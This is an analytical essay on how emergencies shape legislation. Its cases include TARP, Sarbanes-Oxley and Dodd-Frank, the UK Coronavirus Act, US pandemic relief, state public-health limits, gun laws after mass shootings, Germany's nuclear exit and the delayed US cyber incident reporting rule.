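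The resulting Emergency Economic Stabilization Act kept the Treasury's core request, now called the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress released the money in stages and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Some other additions interfered with the original plan. Congressional staff insisted that the government receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares, in any firm that sold it assets. Each auction bid would then have combined the price of a mortgage security with the value of a claim on the bidder, making bids hard to compare.

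Another clause required the Treasury to prevent sellers from charging more for an asset than they had paid. Swagel believed this discouraged investors from buying bad assets from the banks early, although the law's purpose was to remove those assets.

### From buying assets to buying shares

The Act did not calm the markets, and the Dow Jones index fell 18% in the following week. Meanwhile, the Treasury found that its plan to buy mortgage-backed securities would be slow, because there were more than 20,000 to price, each with its own pool of loans. Advisers expected that even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Buying bank shares was quicker and did more per dollar, because a dollar of new capital supports $8 to $12 of lending, according to Jester and colleagues.

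Officials worked out the terms between October 9 and October 13, when Paulson presented them to the heads of the nine largest banks. The Treasury would spend $250 billion on non-voting preferred shares that paid a 5% dividend for five years and 9% after that. Because it had no power to force banks to accept, it made the terms attractive and invited healthy banks as well as weak ones, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as being in trouble. On November 12 Paulson dropped the asset purchases, as the law firm Reinhart reported in *Treasury Will Not Purchase Toxic Assets*.

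### What broad discretion contributed

Within two weeks of Congress passing a law to buy bad mortgage assets, the Treasury was using it to buy shares in banks. The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) allowed this because it defined "troubled assets" as mortgages and related securities issued by March 14, 2008, and "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury secretary considered necessary for financial stability. To use the second part of this definition, the secretary had to consult the Federal Reserve's chairman and notify Congress in writing.

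According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*, the three-page bill covered only mortgage-related assets. Swagel argues that even this wording allowed some capital injections, since shares in a company that issues mortgages are arguably mortgage-related. The added clause made the power explicit and extended it to firms with no mortgage business. The Treasury later used the clause to support the car industry.

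Without that clause, the Treasury might have had to ask the House for a third vote while markets were falling, on a measure that Swagel thinks it would have rejected. Discretion let officials correct a poor design in days and avoid a vote they expected to lose. Swagel insists that Paulson sincerely intended to buy assets when he made the request. But Jester and colleagues write that they had always doubted the plan and wanted broad authority for that reason. They add that Paulson came to agree between the two House votes and told President Bush that buying stakes in banks would probably be necessary. The House therefore approved a plan on October 3 that Paulson already expected to change.

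The effect of the share purchases is harder to judge. Jester and colleagues say that the programme largely fulfilled its purpose and earned taxpayers a profit, but they helped to design it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation began guaranteeing banks' new debt at the same time, and Swagel cites research that attributes most of the financial benefit to those guarantees. Citigroup and Bank of America needed more help within months.

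Discretion also helped because officials already had an alternative. The April memo had listed capital injections, and Treasury staff had been working on ways to carry them out. Broad powers would have helped much less if staff had not started looking for a second plan until October.

The same freedom drew criticism. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to watch the programme, examined in *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009) how the Treasury had stretched the funds well beyond the sum appropriated. The political scientist Philip Wallach calls the response an "adhocracy" in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* because officials persistently failed to set out clear principles for it. He finds this failure understandable during the Bear Stearns rescue, but less so later.

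Posner and Vermeule think that broad delegation is close to inevitable. Legislators in an emergency know that they don't understand what is happening, and the public wants speed, so the legislature gives the executive power and hopes for the best. This happened in both 2001 and 2008, but the Bush administration asserted its authority less aggressively in 2008. Posner and Vermeule attribute the difference partly to the popularity and credibility the administration had lost in between. If they are right, a government's powers in a future crisis will depend partly on how much people trust whoever is in office.

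### Romano and Coffee on laws made after a crash

Legal scholars had been arguing about crisis legislation since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a corporate accounting law that Congress passed after fraud scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School attacked the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). The argument grew after the 2008 crash, when Congress passed the far larger Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. John Coffee of Columbia Law School answered Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012).

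Romano (2024) and *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) both say that major financial laws usually follow crises. Romano reports a statistical association between the two, and finds that laws passed after crises differ significantly in their regulatory impact from those passed in calm periods. The 2021 paper disputes the idea that panic and haste explain most such laws. The two findings are partly compatible, because crises could make legislation more likely even if many laws passed without one. A large regulatory impact also doesn't make a law bad.

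The main disagreement is whether lawmakers could do better by waiting until the crisis has passed. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues for waiting because nobody understands a crash while it is happening. Legislators who want to be re-elected must still be seen to act, so they pass whatever proposals are available. In her view, more expertise would not solve this, since the international capital rules known as Basel II, which relied on the banks' own risk ratings, failed too. She thinks legislators would write better laws if they waited until people agreed on what had gone wrong.

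Coffee replies that reform would then never pass. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Banks are few, well funded and directly affected by regulation, while investors and taxpayers are many and each has little at stake. The industry can therefore block reform in ordinary times. A crash makes the public angry enough for politicians to overcome that resistance, but only for a while. His evidence is largely historical. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 followed the crash of 1929, and Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank followed later disasters.

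That sequence is consistent with his theory, but it can't show that the same laws were impossible earlier. Paulson's two attempts to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are better evidence, because only the one he made in a crisis succeeded.

In terms of the earlier worked example, Coffee's argument is about the chance that a measure is adopted at all, and Romano's is about the share of adopted measures that are crude. Both could be right. If so, a government that postponed a measure could adopt it only after a disaster, when it would be most likely to write it badly.

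### The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley

Romano's best evidence is that Congress adopted ready-made ideas with little research behind them. Sarbanes-Oxley required independent audit committees, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. Reformers had promoted these measures for years, but according to Romano, academic studies gave little reason to expect them to improve companies' performance or prevent audit failures. She adds that the measures apparently did nothing to help financial firms survive the crash of 2008. That point is weaker, because Congress passed the law to deal with misleading accounts at public companies, not a collapse in mortgage lending.

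The most expensive and most disputed provision is section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting and, at all but the smallest firms, requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Romano cites studies of the Act's effects on profits, risk-taking and the market for company directors as evidence of considerable costs. But these studies cover the Act as a whole, and evidence of costs alone cannot show whether the benefits were larger.

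A 2010 study by the economist Peter Iliev better isolates the effect of section 404. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance, so he compared firms on either side of that line. Compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which suggests their accounts became harder to inflate. It also imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of these small firms. His result is weak evidence about large companies, which can spread the fixed costs over more business, and share prices do not capture any benefit to investors elsewhere.

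John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that compliance costs were substantial, especially for small companies, but fell over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the law. Financial reporting seemed to improve after 2002, though the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. They judged the research on the Act's overall effect inconclusive. Romano's claim that Congress acted without good evidence is therefore well supported, but later research has not shown that the law did more harm than good.

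### Do crisis laws harden or wear away?

Romano and Coffee also make opposite predictions about what happens next. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, also by Romano, describes a ratchet in which each crisis adds rules that later legislators find hard to remove. Congress took decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, and eight years to exempt the smallest firms from section 404's audit requirement. Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which supervision tightens after a crash and loosens once public anger fades and lobbyists regain their influence.

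Some of the evidence fits either view. The exemption for small firms can be read as a correction that came too late or as a concession that the industry eventually won. Much of the erosion that worries Coffee happens without a repeal, when agencies write weak rules or write them late, so a statute can stay on the books, as Romano predicts, while becoming less effective.

Dodd-Frank was especially open to this because it left so much to agencies. Romano counts 400 rules and 87 studies that the law required, and agencies had missed 104 rule-making deadlines by its first anniversary. One rule the law authorised would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2011 because the Securities and Exchange Commission had analysed its costs and benefits inadequately. Officials had been developing that rule for over a decade, so Romano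 takes its failure as proof that agencies could not handle so much work. But the plaintiff was the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, so the case also illustrates the organised resistance that Coffee describes.

In 2008 the rescue Act gave a single official the discretion to change course within days, with money already available and a crisis forcing him to decide. Dodd-Frank spread its decisions over many agencies and several years, which gave the agencies time to learn but also gave opponents time to organise. Romano suspects that Congress delegated so much partly to avoid blame, since members could claim credit if the rules worked and criticise the agencies if the rules failed.

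Romano's own remedy is an expiry date. As The Regulatory Review describes it, Congress would write criteria for judging the law into the original text, and the law would expire after five or six years unless a review justified keeping it. Romano would also let regulators grant exemptions and run small experiments to give the review evidence. This comes close to meeting Adner and Levinthal's requirements for a genuine option, because the date and criteria are fixed in advance.

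Coffee's argument implies that such an expiry date would mostly help the industry. Five years after a crash, the public has usually lost interest, and the banks could end the law just by blocking a vote to renew it. A well-organised government had to win each renewal of the PATRIOT Act, whereas renewing a safety rule that binds a wealthy industry would depend on the less organised public.

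## COVID-19 emergency laws in Britain and the United States

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the British government already had a draft law for a pandemic. Parliament passed a version of it within a week. American officials had nothing so complete for terrorism in 2001 or for a banking collapse in 2008. In 2020, the US Congress also acted quickly and approved enormous sums, but the agencies distributing the money could not tell who needed it most.

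### A bill written for influenza

The draft came out of Exercise Cygnus, in which more than 950 people rehearsed for a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise ended with a three-day national event in October 2016. The health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which planned for emergencies across government, then led work on a bill to keep health care and essential services running. An official table of lessons from Cygnus, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), describes the bill as a set of "legislative easements" for all four UK nations. One of the first clauses of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), in a version dated January 21, 2020, covers the emergency registration of nurses and other health workers.

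In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that this work had given the government proposals it could rapidly tailor to the new disease (Parallel Parliament, 2020). In the same statement, the minister said that Cygnus had not covered other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. The bill therefore came from planning for a disease that the government expected to cope with rather than stop.

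In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her second report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Baroness Hallett (2025) traces what happened to the draft influenza bill. On February 5, 2020, COBR, the government's emergency committee, decided to plan an emergency bill, and two days later officials briefed the health secretary, Matt Hancock, on the influenza draft. A government paper released by the Inquiry shows that ministers aimed to pass the law by March 31, before the expected peak. COBR settled the bill's contents on March 11, and the government introduced it on March 19. MPs first debated it on March 23, and it became the Coronavirus Act on March 25, after three sitting days in the two Houses.

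Clara Swinson, a senior health official, told the Inquiry that the earlier draft was a main reason there was enough time to pass the bill. Hallett agrees that the work began early but criticises the timetable. Ministers had planned around the peak of infections, but they needed legal restrictions well before then to slow the spread. Officials then had to rush to finish the bill in mid-March, which left little opportunity for consultation or scrutiny. In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick call the Act's contents "shabbily drafted" and argue that the government panicked when it already had suitable laws.

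### Why lockdown rested on a 1984 law

Ministers imposed the lockdown in England under an existing law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as Alexandra Sinclair explained in an article for the Legal Action Group. On March 23, MPs debated the coronavirus bill, and that evening Boris Johnson told the public to stay at home. The bill let ministers restrict gatherings, close premises and detain people who might be infectious, but gave them no general power to confine healthy people to their homes. It became law as the Coronavirus Act on March 25, and the lockdown regulations came into force the next day.

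A 2008 amendment to the 1984 Act let ministers make regulations to prevent the spread of an infectious disease. They had already used this power on February 10 to screen and detain travellers with symptoms. The new bill had not passed when COBR discussed stronger measures on March 20, so COBR's advisers recommended using the 1984 Act. Hallett calls the bill's lack of a lockdown power notable but does not fully explain it. The likely reason is that the bill was not originally planned for suppressing a disease. Opponents challenged the regulations in court, and in December 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the 1984 Act allowed them.

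Ministers had a third choice, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations for the whole UK. Those regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days unless ministers renew them. The government must also show that an emergency exists or is about to occur, that existing law is inadequate and that the need is urgent. Officials doubted that they could meet the urgency test, because they had about eight weeks before the peak and could pass a bill in that time. On February 26 COBR had agreed that a government that foresees an emergency should use other legislation.

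There were also political objections, and a briefing for Johnson warned that the first use of such extreme powers would "signal lack of grip". The leaders of Scotland and Wales later defended the choice of public health law because it let each nation fit its rules to the local spread of the virus. But Johnson told the Inquiry that a single UK-wide approach would have been better. Hallett does not decide between these views. She recommends that the government study whether the 2004 Act could give ministers limited powers for a few weeks while Parliament examines a more specific law.

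By relying on the 1984 Act, ministers could change the rules quickly, but Parliament had little control over them. By March 3, 2022, the government had laid 582 sets of pandemic regulations for England before Parliament, and 118 took effect before Parliament had voted. The need for speed was sometimes doubtful. On May 11, 2020, ministers advised people to wear face coverings, yet they used the urgent procedure for compulsory rules that began between June and August. They amended the international travel regulations 57 times. Police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect, and prosecutors sometimes charged people under regulations that ministers had already replaced.

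Ministers had the power under the old Act to impose restrictions throughout February and most of March, but legal authority achieves little without a decision to use it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the compulsory lockdown of March 23 was justified, but that the four governments had put themselves in that position by failing to act promptly and effectively. Passing the Coronavirus Act earlier would not have prevented that delay.

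### Expiry dates and unused powers

Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers were due to end after two years. Ministers could end them sooner, extend them, or switch individual provisions on and off, but they had to report to Parliament every two months. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether the powers should continue. MPs kept them by 330 votes to 24 on September 30, 2020, by 484 to 76 on March 25, 2021, and without a recorded vote that October. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022.

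These votes gave MPs less control than one might expect from the timetable. MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a group. The lockdown rules were made under the 1984 Act, so they would have stayed in force even if MPs had voted against the Coronavirus Act. Congress had made a similar mistake in 2001, when it put expiry dates on some surveillance powers but not on delayed-notice searches. In both countries, the powers that legislators had the most formal opportunities to review were not always the ones that most needed it.

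Ministers never used the Act's power to ban gatherings and close premises in England. They also never switched on changes for England that would have let officials detain a mentally ill person on one doctor's recommendation instead of two. A government preparing for the worst should expect to need only some of its powers, so leaving some unused does not prove the law was bad. Being able to switch powers on and off was a sensible way to hold the rest in reserve. But available powers could be misused. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed early cases in May 2020, it found that all 44 charges under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people were wrong. Police had used these powers against people who had only broken lockdown rules.

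Other parts of the Act proved useful. Fast-track registration let retired doctors and nurses return to work. A clause allowing the Treasury to issue directions supported the furlough scheme, which paid much of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. Like the broad definition of "troubled assets" in the American rescue law of 2008, that clause let officials settle the details after the vote.

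### The flat $600 a week

The US Congress passed the CARES Act, its main relief law, on March 27, 2020. Democratic senators wanted unemployment benefits to replace each worker's full lost wages. State benefits usually covered about half, up to a limit that ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts. In principle, the simplest design was a federal top-up that differed for each person, but many of the state-run benefit offices could not calculate it.

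The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance During COVID-19* (2021) records the argument over this at a June 2020 hearing. Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia had repeatedly told negotiators the states' technology was too old. Democrats then proposed the same sum for everyone, choosing $600 because it was roughly the gap between the average weekly wage and the average state benefit, $378 in late 2019. Scalia testified at the hearing that some state systems were 40 years old and that one governor had brought in programmers from Latvia.

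For few workers is the gap between wages and state benefits close to the average. If a state pays half of former wages, someone who earned $500 a week receives $250 from the state plus the $600 federal supplement, or 170% of the old wage. Someone who earned $1,600 a week, in a state that caps benefits at $600, receives $1,200, or 75%. Under the half-wage formula, everyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week received more in benefits than in former wages while the supplement lasted.

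Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, combined data on individual earnings with each state's benefit rules to estimate the full range of replacement rates. In their first version, from May 2020, the median eligible worker could receive 134% of lost earnings, about two-thirds could receive more than they had lost, and a fifth could receive at least double. A revised version raised the median to 145% and the share who could receive more than they had lost to 76%. These figures are calculated from what the rules entitled workers to, and many workers waited weeks for the money.

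Before the vote, the Republican senators Tim Scott, Lindsey Graham and Ben Sasse called the flat payment a "drafting error" and threatened to stall the bill, according to The New Republic. But the bill's sponsors had chosen the flat payment knowingly. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) reports that 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, and that states said they would need six to eight months to set up such a cap. A cap would have suited the purpose better, but the first wave of unemployment would have been over before states could apply it. States made the first flat payments on April 4, eight days after the law passed.

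RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) explains that states already worked out applicants' average weekly wages, so calculating a percentage was easy. Putting this into practice was harder. At the June hearing, Scott Sanders, who led the national association of state employment agencies, said that earnings records reached states late, that he did not know how anyone would calculate a percentage for the self-employed, and that states would need time to design and test any change. His members still preferred a flat sum. The first supplement lapsed in July, and when Congress restored one in December 2020, it again chose a flat amount, this time $300.

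The age of the unemployment systems was only part of the problem. The previous record for new claims in a week was 695,000, and in spring 2020 there were 6.6 million in each of two consecutive weeks. No sensible government would keep enough staff for nearly ten times the previous record. But federal money for running the system had also fallen, from $2.21 billion in 2001 to $2.14 billion in 2020 before adjusting for inflation, as Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project told the committee. José Javier Rodríguez, a Democratic state senator from Florida, said his state had ignored repeated audits of its system since 2013.

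Republicans argued that the high payments would discourage people from returning to work. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, predicted that extending the $600 payment for six months would probably lower employment in the second half of 2020. Wyden replied that if the payment was deterring workers, they could not be returning in large numbers, as Scalia said they were. That reply is weak, since some workers can return while others stay away. A stronger defence is that keeping people at home was useful while the virus was spreading, though nobody would deliberately pay the largest bonuses, relative to former wages, to the lowest earners.

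### Payroll loans for almost every small firm

The CARES Act also created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to firms with fewer than 500 employees and forgave the loans if they kept up employment and wages. Congress provided $350 billion in March, $320 billion in April and $285 billion in December. Firms only had to attest that the pandemic had substantially affected them. No federal agency had a system for checking the finances of millions of small businesses, so the Small Business Administration guaranteed the loans and private banks issued them.

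The firms that took part accounted for around 94% of employment at eligible firms, and the programme lent roughly $500 billion within a few months. Reaching so many firms was an administrative success, but it also meant that money went to healthy and failing firms in nearly equal proportions. Banks seem to have served existing customers first, so larger firms tended to get their money sooner.

*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records to estimate how many jobs the loans saved. It compared firms with 401 to 500 employees, most of which qualified, with firms of 501 to 600, most of which did not. Employment fell at the same rate in both groups until the loans began, and about a month later it had fallen roughly 4% less at the smaller firms. The gap had disappeared by September. Because this comparison might miss larger effects at very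 small firms, the paper also compared firms with fewer than 50 employees that received loans early with similar firms that received them later. Five weeks after a loan, employment was about 12% higher at the early recipients.

The Paycheck Protection Program loans of 2020 preserved between 1.98 million and 3 million job-years (one job kept for one year), depending on the estimate used for small firms. Each job-year cost between $169,000 and $258,000, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings according to the study's companion paper, *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022). Only 23% to 34% of the money supported jobs that would otherwise have been lost. The rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers, and the richest fifth of households received about 72% of the total.

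Autor and colleagues nevertheless defend Congress's decision because they think better targeting would have slowed the loans substantially. They cite research finding that even slightly earlier loans did more for employment. The loans of 2021 provide a partial test. Congress required firms seeking a second loan to show a large fall in revenue, and the money did go more often to states with heavy job losses. Yet the researchers found no sign that these loans raised employment, perhaps because the economy was already recovering. If so, a better-designed measure that arrives too late can achieve less than a wasteful one that arrives on time.

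This defence covers the shortage of information in March 2020 but not everything Congress did later, when it had more time to think. In June Congress loosened the conditions for forgiveness, after most firms had already received their loans. A later change let firms deduct expenses they had paid with forgiven loans, at an estimated cost of $100 billion in lost tax revenue. Neither change helped money reach a firm before it had to lay people off, so the need for speed explains only part of the waste.

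Other wealthy countries had better systems for delivering pandemic aid. Canada paid wage subsidies only to firms whose revenue had fallen by at least 30%, a threshold it later lowered to 10%. Several countries already had systems for recording workers' hours and topping up reduced pay. Autor and colleagues therefore argue that the American design was necessary only because the country lacked alternatives, and they urge it to build such systems before the next emergency. The American schemes suggest that preparing for a crisis must include building the administrative systems to carry out a law as well as drafting it.

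### State limits on public health powers

A government that spends badly in one emergency can still spend in the next, but its powers over people's movements and businesses are more vulnerable, because using them creates opponents who can change the law. In 2020, American governors and health officials relied on old state statutes to close businesses, limit gatherings and require masks. Many state legislatures then restricted those statutes before the pandemic ended.

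On October 2, 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had used during the pandemic. The legislature repealed the law in July 2021 after a petition campaign. On February 2, 2021, Kentucky's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill that makes many emergency restrictions expire after 30 days unless legislators extend them. On May 18, 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration expires after 21 days, instead of 90, unless the legislature extends it.

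Those three states had Democratic governors and Republican legislatures, so party rivalry explains part of the reaction. It doesn't explain Ohio, where a Republican legislature overrode the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine, on March 24, 2021. The new law let legislators cancel health orders and barred local health boards from quarantining people who had neither a diagnosis nor direct contact with a diagnosed person.

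Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority by September 2021. In at least 16, legislators had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. By March 2023, the Washington Post counted at least 30 states with new limits. Nearly every state had used emergency powers, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them. Still, the timing and content of the laws strongly suggest that they were related to the orders of 2020.

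The counts combine laws with very different consequences. A rule that an emergency order ends after 30 days unless legislators renew it resembles Hallett's recommendation that urgent regulations in Britain expire after about two months. It lets a governor act at once and may make strong powers easier to accept. A ban on mask orders or a narrow definition of who may be quarantined is riskier, because it is a response to COVID-19 that also covers diseases that may spread differently or kill far more people. Ohio's quarantine rule, for instance, could seriously hinder officials who needed to isolate travellers from an affected area before anyone knew who had met whom.

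In the option models from economics, an option ends once it is used, because a firm that has built its factory no longer needs the right to build it. But a government may need the same health power again within a few years. The American experience suggests that whether the power is still available then depends partly on how the government used it the first time, including how long the restrictions lasted and whether elected legislators could vote on them.

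## Shocks followed by no law, the opposite law or a late one

The PATRIOT Act, the bank rescue and the pandemic laws are famous partly because they passed. Events that alarmed the public but led to no law rarely become case studies. Because of this selection bias, people who learn about crises from famous laws will overestimate how often a crisis produces one.

The same bias can make preparation look more effective than it is. Suppose advocates had a proposal ready before each of twenty shocks, and legislatures adopted it after four of them. Someone who studies only the four laws will find that each began as a prepared proposal, although preparation succeeded only one time in five. gabsherm argues from three laws that passed (the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 rescue and a 2022 law on cyberattacks) that proposals written beforehand almost entirely determine what crisis legislation contains. That may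 be true of the laws that pass, but these examples can't show how often a prepared proposal fails.

### Mass shootings and American gun laws

American mass shootings are a useful correction because researchers can count all of them, whether or not a law followed. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin did this in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) for public shootings that killed at least four people and had no link to other crime, such as gang violence. Using firearm bills and laws from all fifty states between 1989 and 2014, they compared a state's lawmaking in the year after a shooting with its lawmaking in other years and with lawmaking in states that had no shooting. Because nobody can predict which state will suffer a mass shooting in a given year, the difference is a reasonable estimate of the shooting's effect.

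One study found that a single mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state by 15%, but it found no statistically significant increase in laws that tightened gun restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened restrictions rose by about 120%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Many supporters of such laws would consider this a reasonable response because they believe that armed citizens can stop an attacker. The shootings gave each party a new reason to propose laws it already favoured, and the party in power could pass its own.

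A later paper, *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025), scored each of 14,585 state legislators on gun policy from their votes between 2011 and 2022, then checked whether 90 legislators changed their voting after a mass shooting in their own district. The average change was close to zero, and the data rule out a shift larger than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators. This fits the earlier study fairly well, since party leaders can bring different bills to a vote without any member changing position. However, the comparison could miss the effect of a shooting that moved legislators across the country equally.

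Public opinion does not explain the result. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 92% of American adults, including 90% of Republicans, favoured background checks for all gun sales. Five California legislators who had experienced a shooting in their district told the researchers that they had little freedom to break with their party. One Republican described being warned that each tweet about gun control would cost the party a million dollars to defend the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this account, but they did confirm that the legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days.

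There is better evidence on campaign spending. *Financial Firepower* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2025) found that pro-gun political action committees, which raise and spend funds on elections, gave 30.2% more to candidates in closely contested House districts after a fatal school shooting. Their giving did not change significantly after school shootings without deaths or after other mass shootings. Within two months of an election, the increase was 1,730%. The Stanford Daily's *Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find* (2026) gives a later figure of 2,820%, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but both figures show that giving rose.

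Voters do seem to punish Republicans a little. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, estimates that a mass shooting lowers the party's vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens. A loss of that size can change the result only in a close race, which is also where the committees concentrate their money. Baldwin and colleagues review other research that found no measurable effect of school shootings on turnout or on whether voters held incumbents accountable.

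Some shootings did lead to stricter laws. After a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, two Republicans representing the area helped pass a strict gun law in Connecticut. Congress passed a limited federal law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The gun-control group Everytown, in *State-Level Firearm-Safety Laws at the Turn of the 21st Century*, finds that states enacted many more gun-safety laws after Sandy Hook and again after the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas. By its count, states also diverged between 1999 and 2023, with Colorado going from 14 such laws to 63 and Arkansas from 42 to 23. Elections changed party control in some states over those years, so the counts can't isolate the effect of the shootings.

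A legislature can also respond to a shock while avoiding the disputed measure. *Responses to School Shootings* (Marinelli, 2024) reports that Texas and Tennessee responded to school shootings by paying for school police, cameras and metal detectors. A bill to raise the minimum age for buying guns failed in Texas, and one to let courts disarm people they judged dangerous failed in Tennessee. A count of laws passed after shootings would include both states, though neither adopted the restrictions that gun-control advocates had ready.

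### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's parliament quickly passed a strong law after the Fukushima accident, but the law may have made the country less safe. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan. Three days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended its own recent decision to keep German reactors running longer.

The dispute was already decades old. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law banning new reactors and limiting existing ones to an average life of 32 years. Merkel, then in opposition, objected. In 2006, as chancellor, she said she would always consider it "absurd to shut down technologically safe nuclear power plants", according to the German broadcaster DW.

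After the 2009 election, Merkel formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, and parliament amended the law to let seven reactors run eight years longer and the other ten fourteen years longer. *After Fukushima*, published by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste, dates the amendment to December 2010, three months before the Fukushima accident.

The suspension was to last three months, during which the seven oldest reactors stood idle and inspectors reviewed the whole fleet. On August 6, 2011, a new law cancelled the extension, restored the 2002 limits and immediately withdrew eight reactors' permission to operate. The remaining nine were to close by the end of 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), more than 80% of the Bundestag voted for the bill, and the Left Party objected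 only because it wanted a faster exit that was written into the constitution.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power stations to estimate how Germany's power system would have run without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of a nuclear accident to consider the exit worthwhile.

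The government's Ethics Commission had argued for the exit in *Germany's energy transition* (2011), which it wrote in eight weeks. Some members rejected nuclear power outright because an accident could become uncontrollable, while others weighed its risks against those of the alternatives. Both groups agreed that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade because less risky sources were available. Fukushima had also shaken public trust in experts' safety assurances, and the commission thought citizens no longer wanted to leave the question to expert committees. In Clean Energy Wire's *An 'historic achievement'* (2021), the environment ministry said the exit had also settled a long conflict and avoided more nuclear waste.

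An estimate of deaths from coal smoke can't settle how much a society should give up to rule out a rare catastrophe. But the commission's condition was that reactors should run only until a less risky supply could replace them, and it believed Germany could already replace the 8.5 gigawatts it wanted to shut down at once. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, much of the replacement was more dangerous than the reactors. The safety reviews also found German plants highly robust, although they recommended better emergency preparations.

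The three-month suspension was sensible because it gave the government time to learn and could be reversed. Closing reactors permanently gave up that flexibility. Fukushima accounts for only part of the closures' cost, though, because under the 2002 law the last reactor would have closed in about 2022 anyway. The accident mostly restored an older policy and brought some closures forward.

### SolarWinds and the reporting law

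A well-prepared law can also come too late. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose customers included federal agencies. The government had relied largely on companies to report such attacks voluntarily.

Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's cyber defences, had published more than 80 recommendations. One was a national law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report cyber incidents. Congress passed such a law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in March 2022. gabsherm says that CIRCIA drew heavily on the commission's work and that the government implemented roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years.

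SolarWinds was one of several causes. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, and fears of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The commission's proposal was available throughout these events, and Congress took fifteen months after SolarWinds to act on it.

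The Act requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. These duties take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents they cover. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It then missed a target of May 2026 and set another for September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

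CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then, almost six years had passed since the hack became public, and more than four and a half since the president signed the law. Only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Companies could report voluntarily, using a more detailed form that CISA had introduced on November 9.

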